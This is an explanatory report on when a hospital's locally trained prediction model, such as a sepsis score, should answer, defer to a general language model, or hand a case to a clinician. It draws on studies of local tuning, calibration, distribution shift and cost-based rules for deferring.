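# When a locally specialized model should defer to general knowledge or to a human

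## What a locally specialized model is and what it can do with an unfamiliar case

A locally specialized model is a machine-learning model that one institution has trained or tuned on its own data, population and practices. Hospitals use such models for narrow, frequent predictions, such as which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. The model's home population is the patients whose records the hospital used to train and calibrate it, and it is often the best predictor available for them. Problems arise with an outside case, which differs from the home population in a way that matters for the answer. Banks and other institutions with their own records have the same problem, as PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* describes, but the measured evidence is mostly clinical.

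Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, has a sepsis model of this kind. The software company Epic designed it, and the group trained it on about 250,000 adult hospital encounters from the first five months of 2023. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to calculate a score between 0 and 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model on 198,494 encounters in 2024, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Only 1,397 of these encounters were obstetric admissions, and the patient developed sepsis in only one of them, by the definition used to train the model. If the training months were even roughly similar, the model had almost no septic obstetric patients to learn from.

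Suppose a woman in late pregnancy has a quick pulse, lowish blood pressure and a raised white-cell count. That combination would suggest infection in most adults, but it may be normal for her, because normal pregnancy lowers blood pressure and raises heart rate and white-cell count. Amarasinghe, Knight and Knight (2026), in *Immunology of pregnancy and sepsis*, describe how these changes can mimic early sepsis or hide it. The model will still produce a score for her, and nothing about the number will distinguish it from the scores of patients the model fits.

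### How a model becomes local

Training from scratch gives a hospital the most local model, since every parameter is learned from its own records. Mass General Brigham came close to this by training a model on its own patients' data, with the architecture and inputs set by Epic. The resulting model reflects how measurements and outcomes are related in those hospitals, including local quirks. Training from scratch takes a great deal of data, and language models trained this way rarely use local data alone. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes NYU Langone's Lang1 models, which were pretrained on 80 billion tokens (word fragments) from the health system's records and 627 billion from the internet, then tuned for tasks such as predicting readmission. About a ninth of the pretraining text was the health system's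 own.

Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on local records. The hospital needs the model's weights and a set of local cases with known outcomes, but not the original patients' data. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, fine-tuned a COVID-19 screening network this way at four NHS hospital trusts in England. Fine-tuning adds local detail to knowledge from elsewhere, and some of that detail is convention rather than medicine. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026), a model that drafts reports on brain-wave recordings kept much of the medical content when its developers moved it to a second site, but did not reproduce that site's reporting style. Yang and colleagues also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new patients overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones,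 which could make it less reliable on cases from outside the hospital.

Recalibration changes how the hospital reads the model's output without changing the model itself. A hospital can map raw scores onto the rates of illness it observes, or move the cut-off at which the score triggers an alert. Yang and colleagues tested moving the cut-off, which requires only the scores and some local outcomes. At one trust, this raised the average share of infections detected from 71% to 88%. Sepsis models also need local cut-offs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the same Epic model at four other health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. But moving a cut-off does not change the order in which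 the model ranks patients, so it cannot correct a model that ranks the pregnant woman wrongly.

Retrieval of local protocols works differently. A general model, meaning one trained on broad data without the institution's own records, receives the relevant local documents along with the question. Sheba Medical Center (2026), a large Israeli hospital, announced such an arrangement with OpenAI in July. The hospital can supply its protocols, care pathways and policies, and OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data. These documents add the hospital's written rules but no statistics on how often local patients with a given set of readings developed sepsis, so the system remains a general model with access to local documents.

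### Three options

A local model can score the pregnant patient as usual, defer to a general model, or defer to a human. Abstaining means withholding the score, and deferring means abstaining and handing the case to a named recipient, which here could be a large language model that reads her chart or the obstetric team. The options differ in the errors, delay and staff time they involve, and in what each recipient can contribute. A general model has broader knowledge because its training text covers pregnancy, rare diseases and other hospitals' patients. A clinician can examine the woman, ask her questions and order a test.

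*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a medical system built from the same three parties: a general language model, specialist models for tasks such as reading images, and clinicians. The general model coordinates the system and calls the specialist models when needed. In a hospital that already runs a local model, however, the local model receives the case first, and the hospital needs a way to decide whether to pass the case on.

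Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know" when its uncertainty about a patient is large, so that a clinician can take a second look or collect more data. They noted that doctors do this instinctively with unusual cases, but that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. The idea was much older in engineering (they cite C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition), and their contribution was to argue for its use in medicine. In their account, a model that abstains could still show the clinician its score, with a warning that the case needs human review.

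They drew 1,000 resampled versions of a heart-disease dataset, trained a simple risk model on each, and compared the models' predictions for the same two patients. The average predicted risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A 55% risk already leaves it uncertain whether the patient is ill. The standard deviation measures a separate uncertainty, which is how much the estimate depends on which patients were in the training data. A large standard deviation is a reason to ask for more information before acting.

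Kompa and colleagues meant a second opinion from a human. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* repeated their demand in February 2026 and noted that most current models still lack the capability. The paper is an introduction for clinicians that grew out of one hospital's own model for a rare chest tumour.

### Measuring a model that may decline

Selective prediction is the study of models that answer some cases and abstain on the rest. In Kompa and colleagues' version, a model *f* has a selection function *g* that scores how far to trust its answer to each case *x*. The model answers with *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) is at least some threshold *h*, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective error is the error rate among those. If a model sees 1,000 patients, answers 900 and gets 27 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective error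 is 3%. A stricter threshold might leave 700 answers with 7 errors, which is 70% coverage and 1% selective error. It is easy to improve either figure by worsening the other, so both are needed to judge a model.

Success then depends on whether *g* is low for the right patients. The obvious choice for *g* is the model's own confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. The Mass General Brigham score is not calibrated as it stands, because Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even good calibration is an average over some population, though. Obstetric admissions made up 0.7% of the encounters in their study, so a model could be badly wrong about nearly all of them without noticeably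 changing the average.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now used on. It is one reason intensive-care models brought in from another hospital did worse than local ones in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*. Kompa and colleagues describe two standard forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but a given set of readings still carries the same risk. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but sick patients still look the same as before. Pregnancy fits neither description well, because the same readings mean something different in a pregnant patient.

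They therefore seem optimistic in expecting a properly calibrated model to report high uncertainty when a patient's values fall outside the ranges in its training data. Their example was a scan of a person with mirrored organs, which any organ-finding model ought to flag. But a pregnant woman's values may all lie inside the usual ranges, with only their combination with pregnancy being unfamiliar, and a model can still give a prediction for her with full confidence.

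### Four reasons for being out of depth

A model's answer can be unreliable for different reasons, and whether it should defer to general knowledge or to a human depends on the reason. Several of the comparisons below use the AUROC, a standard measure of ranking. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

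A pregnant woman is a clear example of an unfamiliar patient. The AUROC for obstetric admissions in Dutta and colleagues' study was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, but each figure rests on a single septic patient, so a hospital can't use either to predict how the model will perform on the next one. Deferring to a general model or to an obstetrician might help. A general model can draw on medical knowledge about pregnancy, and an obstetrician can also examine her. There is some evidence that such knowledge matters. *Early warning systems for identifying severe maternal outcomes* (Chimwaza, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 bedside warning scores on 2,560 women with infections in 46 countries. The scores designed for obstetrics or for sepsis did better than the general ones, but none was accurate enough to use alone.

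A specialized model can still predict well on unfamiliar cases. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* (Arnolds, Carey and colleagues, 2022) applied a machine-learning score built on general medical and surgical patients, unchanged, to 19,611 women on the obstetric wards of one Chicago hospital. The score predicted death or transfer to intensive care with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the best maternity-specific score. However, only 43 women had that outcome, and for infection, which is closer to the sepsis question, heart rate alone (0.79) did slightly better than the score (0.77). Still, a rule that deferred on every obstetric patient would have discarded good predictions.

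A case can also be unfamiliar because local practice or the definition of the outcome differs from what the model was trained on. Hospitals do not agree on what counts as sepsis, for example. In the same 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3, the research definition used to train the model, 3,881 by the definition US public health authorities use for surveillance, and 2,366 by the definition used for hospital quality reporting. A manager who uses the model's score to predict next quarter's quality figures is using it for an outcome it was not trained to predict, even if every patient resembles those in its training data.

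Hospitals differ in their practices as well as their definitions. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) transferred two models from a Boston intensive-care unit to databases from elsewhere. The mortality model worked well when retrained on local data. For predicting discharge within 48 hours, training a new model on local data worked as well as or better than reusing the Boston model in every database. They attribute this to discharge depending more on how a unit organizes itself than on physiology. Such a case is best referred to a person who knows the unit. A general model could help if given the local protocol, but without it may well give an answer that is sensible only for some other hospital.

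Sometimes the patient is ordinary but the chart is incomplete. The Epic model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues discarded them on the company's advice. This is a crude abstention rule, and it doesn't specify who should take the case instead. Depending on the health system, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour, before a blood count was back. A general model could point out which result is missing, but it would be reading the same incomplete chart, so the case needs someone who can draw blood.

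Intensive-care patients are familiar to a hospital's model but can still be hard to assess. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers think this is because nearly all intensive-care patients are already very ill, with abnormal readings and failing organs, so there is less to distinguish those who will develop sepsis from those who will not. Part of the remaining uncertainty may be what Kompa and colleagues call irreducible noise, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. A second model with the same readings has little to add. A clinician at the bedside may notice something missing from the record, or may be just as unsure but can still decide to watch the patient closely.

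These reasons can also apply to the same case. If the pregnant woman is in her first hour at the hospital and her blood count is not back, getting the count will complete her chart, but the model will still have seen hardly any patients like her.

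## What local tuning gains and how far it carries

Before a hospital defers any case from its local model, it needs to know how much better that model is than a general one on the hospital's own patients, and how far the advantage extends to other patients. NYU Langone, the New York health system that developed Lang1, has published detailed measurements of both.

### The advantage at home

Lang1's precursor was NYUTron, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) described in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They trained a language model of 109 million parameters, small by present standards, on 7.25 million of the system's clinical notes. They then tuned it separately for five predictions and tested it on notes written after the training period. Its AUROC, reported as a percentage (50% is guessing), ranged from 78.7% for length of stay to 94.9% for death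 in hospital. They also built conventional models for four of the predictions from structured data such as age and past admissions, and NYUTron's AUROC was 5.4 to 14.7 points higher.

Six physicians also read 20 discharge summaries and predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 who were, while the median physician identified half, with the same rate of false alarms. Twenty cases are too few to settle much, but they are a reason to doubt that a doctor reading the same document always predicts better.

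Jiang and colleagues built Lang1 as a larger successor, in versions of 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and kept much the same five tasks. The model uses a discharge note to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. It uses an admission note to predict death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer will refuse the claim. Each task is a multiple-choice question. The test notes date from 2024, later than all the training data.

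After tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 had a mean AUROC of 85.2%. A general model 70 times larger, a version of Llama derived from DeepSeek R1, reached 80.5% after tuning on the same tasks. The full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached 72.5% zero-shot, meaning that it received the note and the question but no training on NYU outcomes. GPT-4o scored 59.5%, but the team couldn't access its probabilities and estimated them from ten sampled answers per question, which gives a coarse ranking.

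The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is also a little uneven. Because of memory limits, the team tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas they retrained every weight of Lang1. Even so, a hospital that can't train its own model could apparently get a good part of the benefit by tuning someone else's.

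Lang1 needed notes labeled with what later happened to the patient before it could predict these outcomes. During pretraining on 80 billion tokens of local notes, its AUROC stayed near or below chance, even as its reading comprehension improved. But pretraining helped it learn more from the labeled notes. With only 100 of them, it beat a Llama model trained on biomedical text by 17.9 points, and with all 362,259 readmission notes it still beat an identical network without pretraining by 4.7 points. Training the 1-billion-parameter version cost about $180,000, which a large health system can afford but a small hospital probably can't.

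### Why death is the exception

DeepSeek R1 did much better on one task than its average suggests. Its AUROC was 94.2% for predicting death in hospital, only 1.7 points behind Lang1, but between 60.4% and 71.1% on four other tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death in a hospital note closely resemble those in published case reports and medical literature, which are included in web training data. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because septic shock means much the same thing in any hospital, whereas a patient's discharge date may depend on whether a nursing home has a free bed.

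DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, so newer comparisons matter. Several use MIMIC, a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that researchers can apply to use. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model adapted on notes from that hospital, so its untuned base model, Qwen3.5-9B, is the cleaner comparison with XGBoost, a decision-tree method trained on up to 1,000 local cases. *HERMES* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini with a simple word-frequency model trained on notes from 11,200 intensive-care patients.

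| Outcome | Patients | Locally trained model | Untuned general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | NYU Langone (Jiang and colleagues) | 95.9% | 94.2% (DeepSeek R1) |
| Death in hospital | Boston, general admissions (Lee and colleagues) | 90.2% | 89.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| Death in hospital | Boston, intensive care (Nguyen and colleagues) | 83.5% | 72.4% (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | Boston (Lee and colleagues) | 80.9% | 75.6% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
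| Readmission within 30 days | Boston, general admissions (Lee and colleagues) | 68.4% | 65.0% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| Readmission within 30 days | Boston, intensive care (Nguyen and colleagues) | 76.8% | 50.1% (GPT-5.4 mini) |

Local models still lead at predicting admission and readmission in these newer tests, and Lee and colleagues probably understate that lead, since they used at most 1,000 of several hundred thousand available training cases. Local models also lead at predicting death, otherwise an exception, when all the patients are in intensive care. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Cedar, a language-model agent that used no training labels. On 250 Boston patients, Cedar was the best model at predicting death within a year of discharge, but it did worse than trained models at predicting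 death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. General medical knowledge may be enough to pick out the very ill patients in a whole hospital, but not to rank patients who are all very ill. The local sepsis model at Mass General Brigham also had trouble with very ill patients.

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-9B are both small, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest general models could do. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that untuned models scored far below every trained model on Boston records, and that asking them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further, but the largest untuned model it tested was the older Llama-3.3-70B. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested frontier models, which gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients but generally did worse than models trained for the task.

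Predicting readmission is hard for trained models as well. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model of medical events that scored 79.9% on this task, up from 77.2% for its predecessor. NYUTron also scored 79.9% in 2023, on different patients and with a fraction of the parameters.

### At another hospital

Epic's original sepsis model is the standard example of the risk in moving a model to a new hospital. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Epic has since changed the product so that hospitals can train it on their own patients, as Mass General Brigham did. The 2021 result no longer applies to the current product, but it still shows that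 a model can perform worse than reported when a hospital adopts it unchanged.

Lang1 transferred much better to another hospital. Jiang and colleagues tuned one copy on NYU readmissions and another on Boston readmissions, then tested both on Boston patients. The Boston-tuned copy scored only 1.2 points higher. When they repeated the test with a general Llama model of the same size, the NYU-tuned copy scored 2.5 points higher, even on Boston patients, probably because NYU had far more labeled notes. So not every local model fails elsewhere.

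This was a fairly easy test, though, because both institutions are large teaching hospitals in the northeastern United States and AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. About 11% of the NYU patients were readmitted, compared with 6% of the Boston patients, so a model calibrated in New York could overstate the risk for nearly every Boston patient without any drop in AUROC.

In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested a Stanford model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and on the Boston records. Stanford had pretrained the model on the coded records of 2.57 million patients. They froze its weights and trained only a simple classifier on top, using local outcomes. In Toronto, the mean AUROC over eight predictions was 88.0%, against 85.5% for a decision-tree model trained there from scratch,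 but this difference could be due to chance. Continuing the pretraining on Toronto records raised the mean to 90.1%, clearly above the local model.

The exception was predicting stays of a week or more. The Toronto decision-tree model scored 86.6%, the frozen Stanford model 81.5%, and the Stanford model with further local pretraining 83.9%. The other predictions were mostly of abnormal blood results, which depend on physiology. Length of stay depends more on how a hospital operates, and Pardo and colleagues concluded the same about discharge from intensive care.

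A model can also fail at a hospital that supplied some of its tuning data. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tuned NYUTron's pretrained weights to predict readmission at four hospitals in one health system and called the result ClinicLLM. On new patients from the second half of 2021, its AUROC was 74.6% at the largest hospital and 51.2%, close to chance, at the smallest. The smallest hospital had supplied only 3,451 of the 161,773 tuning notes.

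Scarcity was only part of the problem, because the model had scored 70.9% on that hospital's notes from the same years as the training data. Anyone who had tested it on a random sample of old records would have thought it usable. Tuning on the small hospital's notes alone raised the score on later notes only to 57.2%. The researchers then added more than 100,000 similar notes from the other hospitals, which raised the score on the older notes to 74.8% but left the score on the later ones at 50.0%.

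ClinicLLM's performance also varied between groups of patients. It scored 80.8% for adults aged 18 to 35 but 64.8% for those over 60, and 74.8% for patients with the least chronic illness but 58.1% for those with the most. Older patients were harder to predict even though they had supplied more tuning notes than any other age group. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the score was 57.8%, and lack of data is a likelier explanation because the tuning data held only 704 of their notes. Two hospitals in the same system differed by 23 points, so distance is a poor guide to whether a model will work at another hospital.

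### Why medical questions reverse the ranking

General models do better when the question is about medicine rather than one hospital's patients. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial tools that answer clinicians' questions. Oermann is the last-named author on both the NYUTron and Lang1 papers.

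TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that general models outperformed specialized clinical tools in three evaluations. On 500 exam-style questions, the general models got between 90.2% and 97.4% right, and the clinical tools got 88.4% and 89.6%. On 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100, and the clinical tools scored 61.3 and 62.6. Clinicians also compared answers to 100 real queries without knowing which system had written them, and rated the general models' answers higher.

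The exam result is weaker than it looks, since Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers also objected that general models have trained on the answers to these public benchmarks. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product. Oermann stands by the study. Two outside researchers told Spichak that the ratings of real queries were the study's most compelling evidence, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the general models' fluency would have helped their ratings.

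A second comparison that month had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and its lead fell to 14.1 points on HealthBench questions. The company also sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. Because OpenEvidence had a stake in this study and the other study has a disputed conflict of interest, it is still unclear which kind of tool gives better answers.

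OpenEvidence and UpToDate are specialized in medicine but not locally, so the dispute has no bearing on Lang1's lead at NYU Langone. A drug interaction is the same in every hospital and textbooks describe it, so a model trained on more text will tend to get it right. But a model that predicts whether a particular insurer will refuse a particular claim needs information found mainly in the hospital's own files. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* gives the same explanation for a smaller case, in which a model of 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's patient requests, sorted them better than larger general and medical models. The task depended on the hospital's administrative rules, such as which keywords mark a refill request, and medical knowledge was little help with those.

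In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tuned small open models on emergency cases from Boston and compared them with an untuned Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best tuned model matched the urgency level recorded at triage in 66.0% of cases, and Claude matched it in 62.7%. On diagnoses for the same set of patients, Claude did better, by 74.4% to 68.8%.

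The lead on urgency amounts to about 14 patients in a test set of roughly 420, and it disappears if a guess one level too urgent also counts as right. A more worrying difference is that one of the tuned models recognized 8 of the 33 patients in the most urgent category, while Claude recognized none. Both results are poor, but the difference is a reason not to treat a general model as the safe choice whenever the local model's answer is in doubt.

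### What tuning can erase

Tuning could also cause the catastrophic forgetting that Yang and colleagues warn of, removing general knowledge that would have helped with the pregnant patient described earlier. Tuning doesn't penalize errors on patients missing from the local data, so if that data includes no pregnant women, a change that improves predictions for elderly men but ruins them for pregnant women will look like an improvement.

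How much a model forgets varies. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medically tuned models did no better than several general ones, and suggested forgetting as one possible reason. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the models also differed in age and size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* made a better comparison. It tested Google's medical model MedGemma against the general Gemma 3 models of the same size and found only minor losses on general benchmarks.

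Lee and colleagues' MedJev was 3.9 points better than the untuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and 2.7 points better at predicting death. But two hours after emergency patients arrived, it was 2.6 points worse at predicting which of them would be admitted, a drop too large to attribute to chance. A hospital that had checked only exam scores and death predictions would have missed this.

Jiang and colleagues saw a related kind of interference when they tuned one model on all five NYU tasks together instead of one at a time. Lang1's average score fell by 0.4 points, while that of a general Llama model of the same size fell by 10.4 points. The researchers think pretraining on clinical notes made Lang1 more robust. Some tuning methods limit the damage. Guo and colleagues froze the Stanford model's weights, so training their classifier could not change them. A hospital that tunes with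 LoRA can remove the added matrices to recover the original model.

Forgetting would matter less if the model's confidence fell along with its knowledge, but training does not ensure this. Lang1 scores each option in a multiple-choice question, and the software rescales those scores to add up to 100%, even when the patient is unlike any in the training data. No option indicates that the patient is unfamiliar. Tuning rewards high probability on the right answer for local cases but does not constrain the model's probabilities for other cases.

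At the smallest hospital, ClinicLLM's ranking of patients by risk was close to random, and its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 42 percentage points on average, twice the gap at the largest hospital. Tuning on the small hospital's own notes cut the gap to 22 points but improved the ranking only a little. So a hospital can correct much of a model's miscalibration and still have a model that barely distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

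General models can be poorly calibrated too. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31% in a group where 2.6% of patients died, even though it ranked patients well by risk. Lee and colleagues cut the average gap between predictions and outcomes from 29 points to about 3 with only 50 labeled local cases. But when they fitted a correction on medical exam questions and applied it to diagnoses from published case reports, the gap grew from 7 points to 11. A model that is well calibrated on its home population may therefore be poorly calibrated on outside cases. Some sepsis models, such as COMPOSER, separately check whether a patient resembles those they were trained on.

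## The rule for choosing between answering, a general model and a human

Whether a local model should answer a question about a patient depends on its chance of being wrong and on the errors and other drawbacks of the alternatives. The usual approach is to compare the expected loss from each option. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the simplest case, in which the only alternative is to abstain with a fixed penalty.

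### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is *L* for a wrong answer, zero for a right answer, and *c* for abstaining. If the model's most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is (1 − *p*) × *L*. The model should abstain when this is more than *c*, that is, when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 10 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

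Because the rule abstains on the cases most likely to be wrong, no other rule that abstains equally often can make fewer errors, provided that the probabilities are exactly right (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*).

When there are only two answers, such as "ill" and "well", the model abstains in a middle band of probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error. The model answers "ill" when the probability of illness is above 80%, answers "well" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between. The exact probability isn't needed, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

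Doctors use a similar band when they can order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes its two thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. The doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, treats it above the upper one, and orders the test between them.

The price of abstaining can differ between patients, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in that form. But a price alone leaves out whether the recipient gets the case right. Chow's rule is the special case in which the recipient never errs, according to Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*

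### Adding a general model and a fallible human

To allow for recipients that make mistakes, a hospital can calculate the same sum for every option:

total cost = consultation cost + (probability of error on this case × cost of an error)

It then chooses the option with the lowest total. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests this form for the cost of deferring, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any number of recipients.

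Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, consulting the general model a loss of 2, and human review a loss of 10. The local model is already running, so using it adds no loss. The human errs on 4% of cases of every kind, while the two models' error rates depend on the patient.

| Patient | Local model | General model | Human | Who takes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% error, cost 2 | 8% error, cost 2 + 8 = 10 | 4% error, cost 10 + 4 = 14 | Local model |
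| Outside the home population | 30% error, cost 30 | 10% error, cost 2 + 10 = 12 | 4% error, cost 10 + 4 = 14 | General model |
| Care turns on unrecorded local facts | 30% error, cost 30 | 25% error, cost 2 + 25 = 27 | 4% error, cost 10 + 4 = 14 | Human |

The local model is equally unreliable on the last two patients, so its confidence can't show that one should go to the general model and the other to a human. The outside patient might be the pregnant woman described earlier, whose readings make sense to anyone who knows how pregnancy changes them. The third might be a patient whose discharge depends on whether a relative can take her home. If nobody has written that down, the general model's medical knowledge won't help.

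A human review costs 8 more than a general-model consultation, which is equivalent to 8 percentage points of error. The general model is therefore the better choice whenever its error rate is below 12%, even though the human is more accurate. This advantage shrinks as the cost of an error rises. If an error costs more than about 133, the outside patient should go to the human too. If it costs less than about 39, the local model should keep the third patient. Between those figures, all three choices stay the same.

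The cost of an error is hard to estimate, so it helps to know how far it can vary without changing a decision. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend testing a range of costs for this reason. They also estimate the cost of a diagnostic error from US malpractice data. They take an average payout of about $500,000 and calculate that roughly one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error, although they also quote a rounder figure of $1,000. This estimate covers only what errors cost defendants in lawsuits and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital should probably treat it as a minimum.

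### Average accuracy and accuracy on the case

The rule uses error rates for the patient in question, and averages over all patients can lead to a different choice. Suppose that 95% of the hospital's patients are like the familiar one above and 5% are like the outside one. The local model then has an average error rate of 3.4%, and the general model 8.1%. If the hospital compared these averages, it would never consult the general model, and its average cost per patient would be 3.4. Sending only the outside patients to the general model would lower that to 2.5.

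In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in real data. They studied a neural network that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the network on about 4%, so judging by averages alone, the network should grade every image. But on about 5% of the images, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the network. Dividing the images between the network and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of this gain came from using the time doctors saved to have several of them grade the same difficult image.

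Deferring to a general model can improve accuracy even when that model is much less accurate overall. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) had two models decide whether sentences from published case reports described a drug's side effect. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text and tuned for this task, was right on 94.8% of 500 sentences, while the general model GPT-5-nano was right on 83.4%. They then trained a simple classifier to predict BioBERT's errors and used it to send 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano, which raised accuracy to 95.8%. Sending the same share at random lowered accuracy to 93.8%.

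GPT-5-nano was right on 89% of the roughly 35 sentences it received. That is below BioBERT's overall accuracy, but the relevant comparison is with BioBERT's accuracy on those same sentences. This must have been only about three-quarters, because the combined system got five more sentences right than BioBERT alone. Five sentences is a small gain, and BioBERT is specialized in biomedicine rather than in one hospital. Still, the experiment shows why a hospital shouldn't reject a general model just because it is less accurate on average.

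### Low confidence is not enough

Chow's rule uses only the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, with one fallible recipient, the best rule is to defer when the recipient's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for consulting the recipient. In the example, consulting the general model carries a penalty equal to 2 percentage points of error. If the local model has a 30% chance of error and the general model 29%, deferring raises the expected loss from 30 to 31 points.

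Confidence works well as a basis for deferring when the recipient is equally reliable on every case. If the human in the example, who always has a 4% error rate, were the only recipient, the local model could defer whenever its own chance of error exceeded 14%. No such cut-off works for the general model, because its reliability varies. For example, when a hospital model has low confidence in its prediction of whether an insurer will refuse a claim, deferring to a general model is unlikely to help, because DeepSeek R1 did poorly on that kind of question at NYU Langone.

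Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to demonstrate the problem. In one experiment, the first model recognized all kinds of objects, and the second had trained on every available dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the others. Deferring on low confidence sent the second model many pictures of other things, which it was bad at classifying. Rules that also accounted for the second model's strengths sent it mostly dogs and were more accurate. In another experiment, some of the categories had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on them. The first model's confidence was low on those pictures, so deferring on low confidence wasted calls to the second model.

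Doctors apply the same logic to laboratory tests. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the treatment, as *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains. If tuberculosis is so likely that the doctor would treat it even after a negative result, the doctor should skip the test. A second model also helps little if it tends to be wrong about the same patients as the first.

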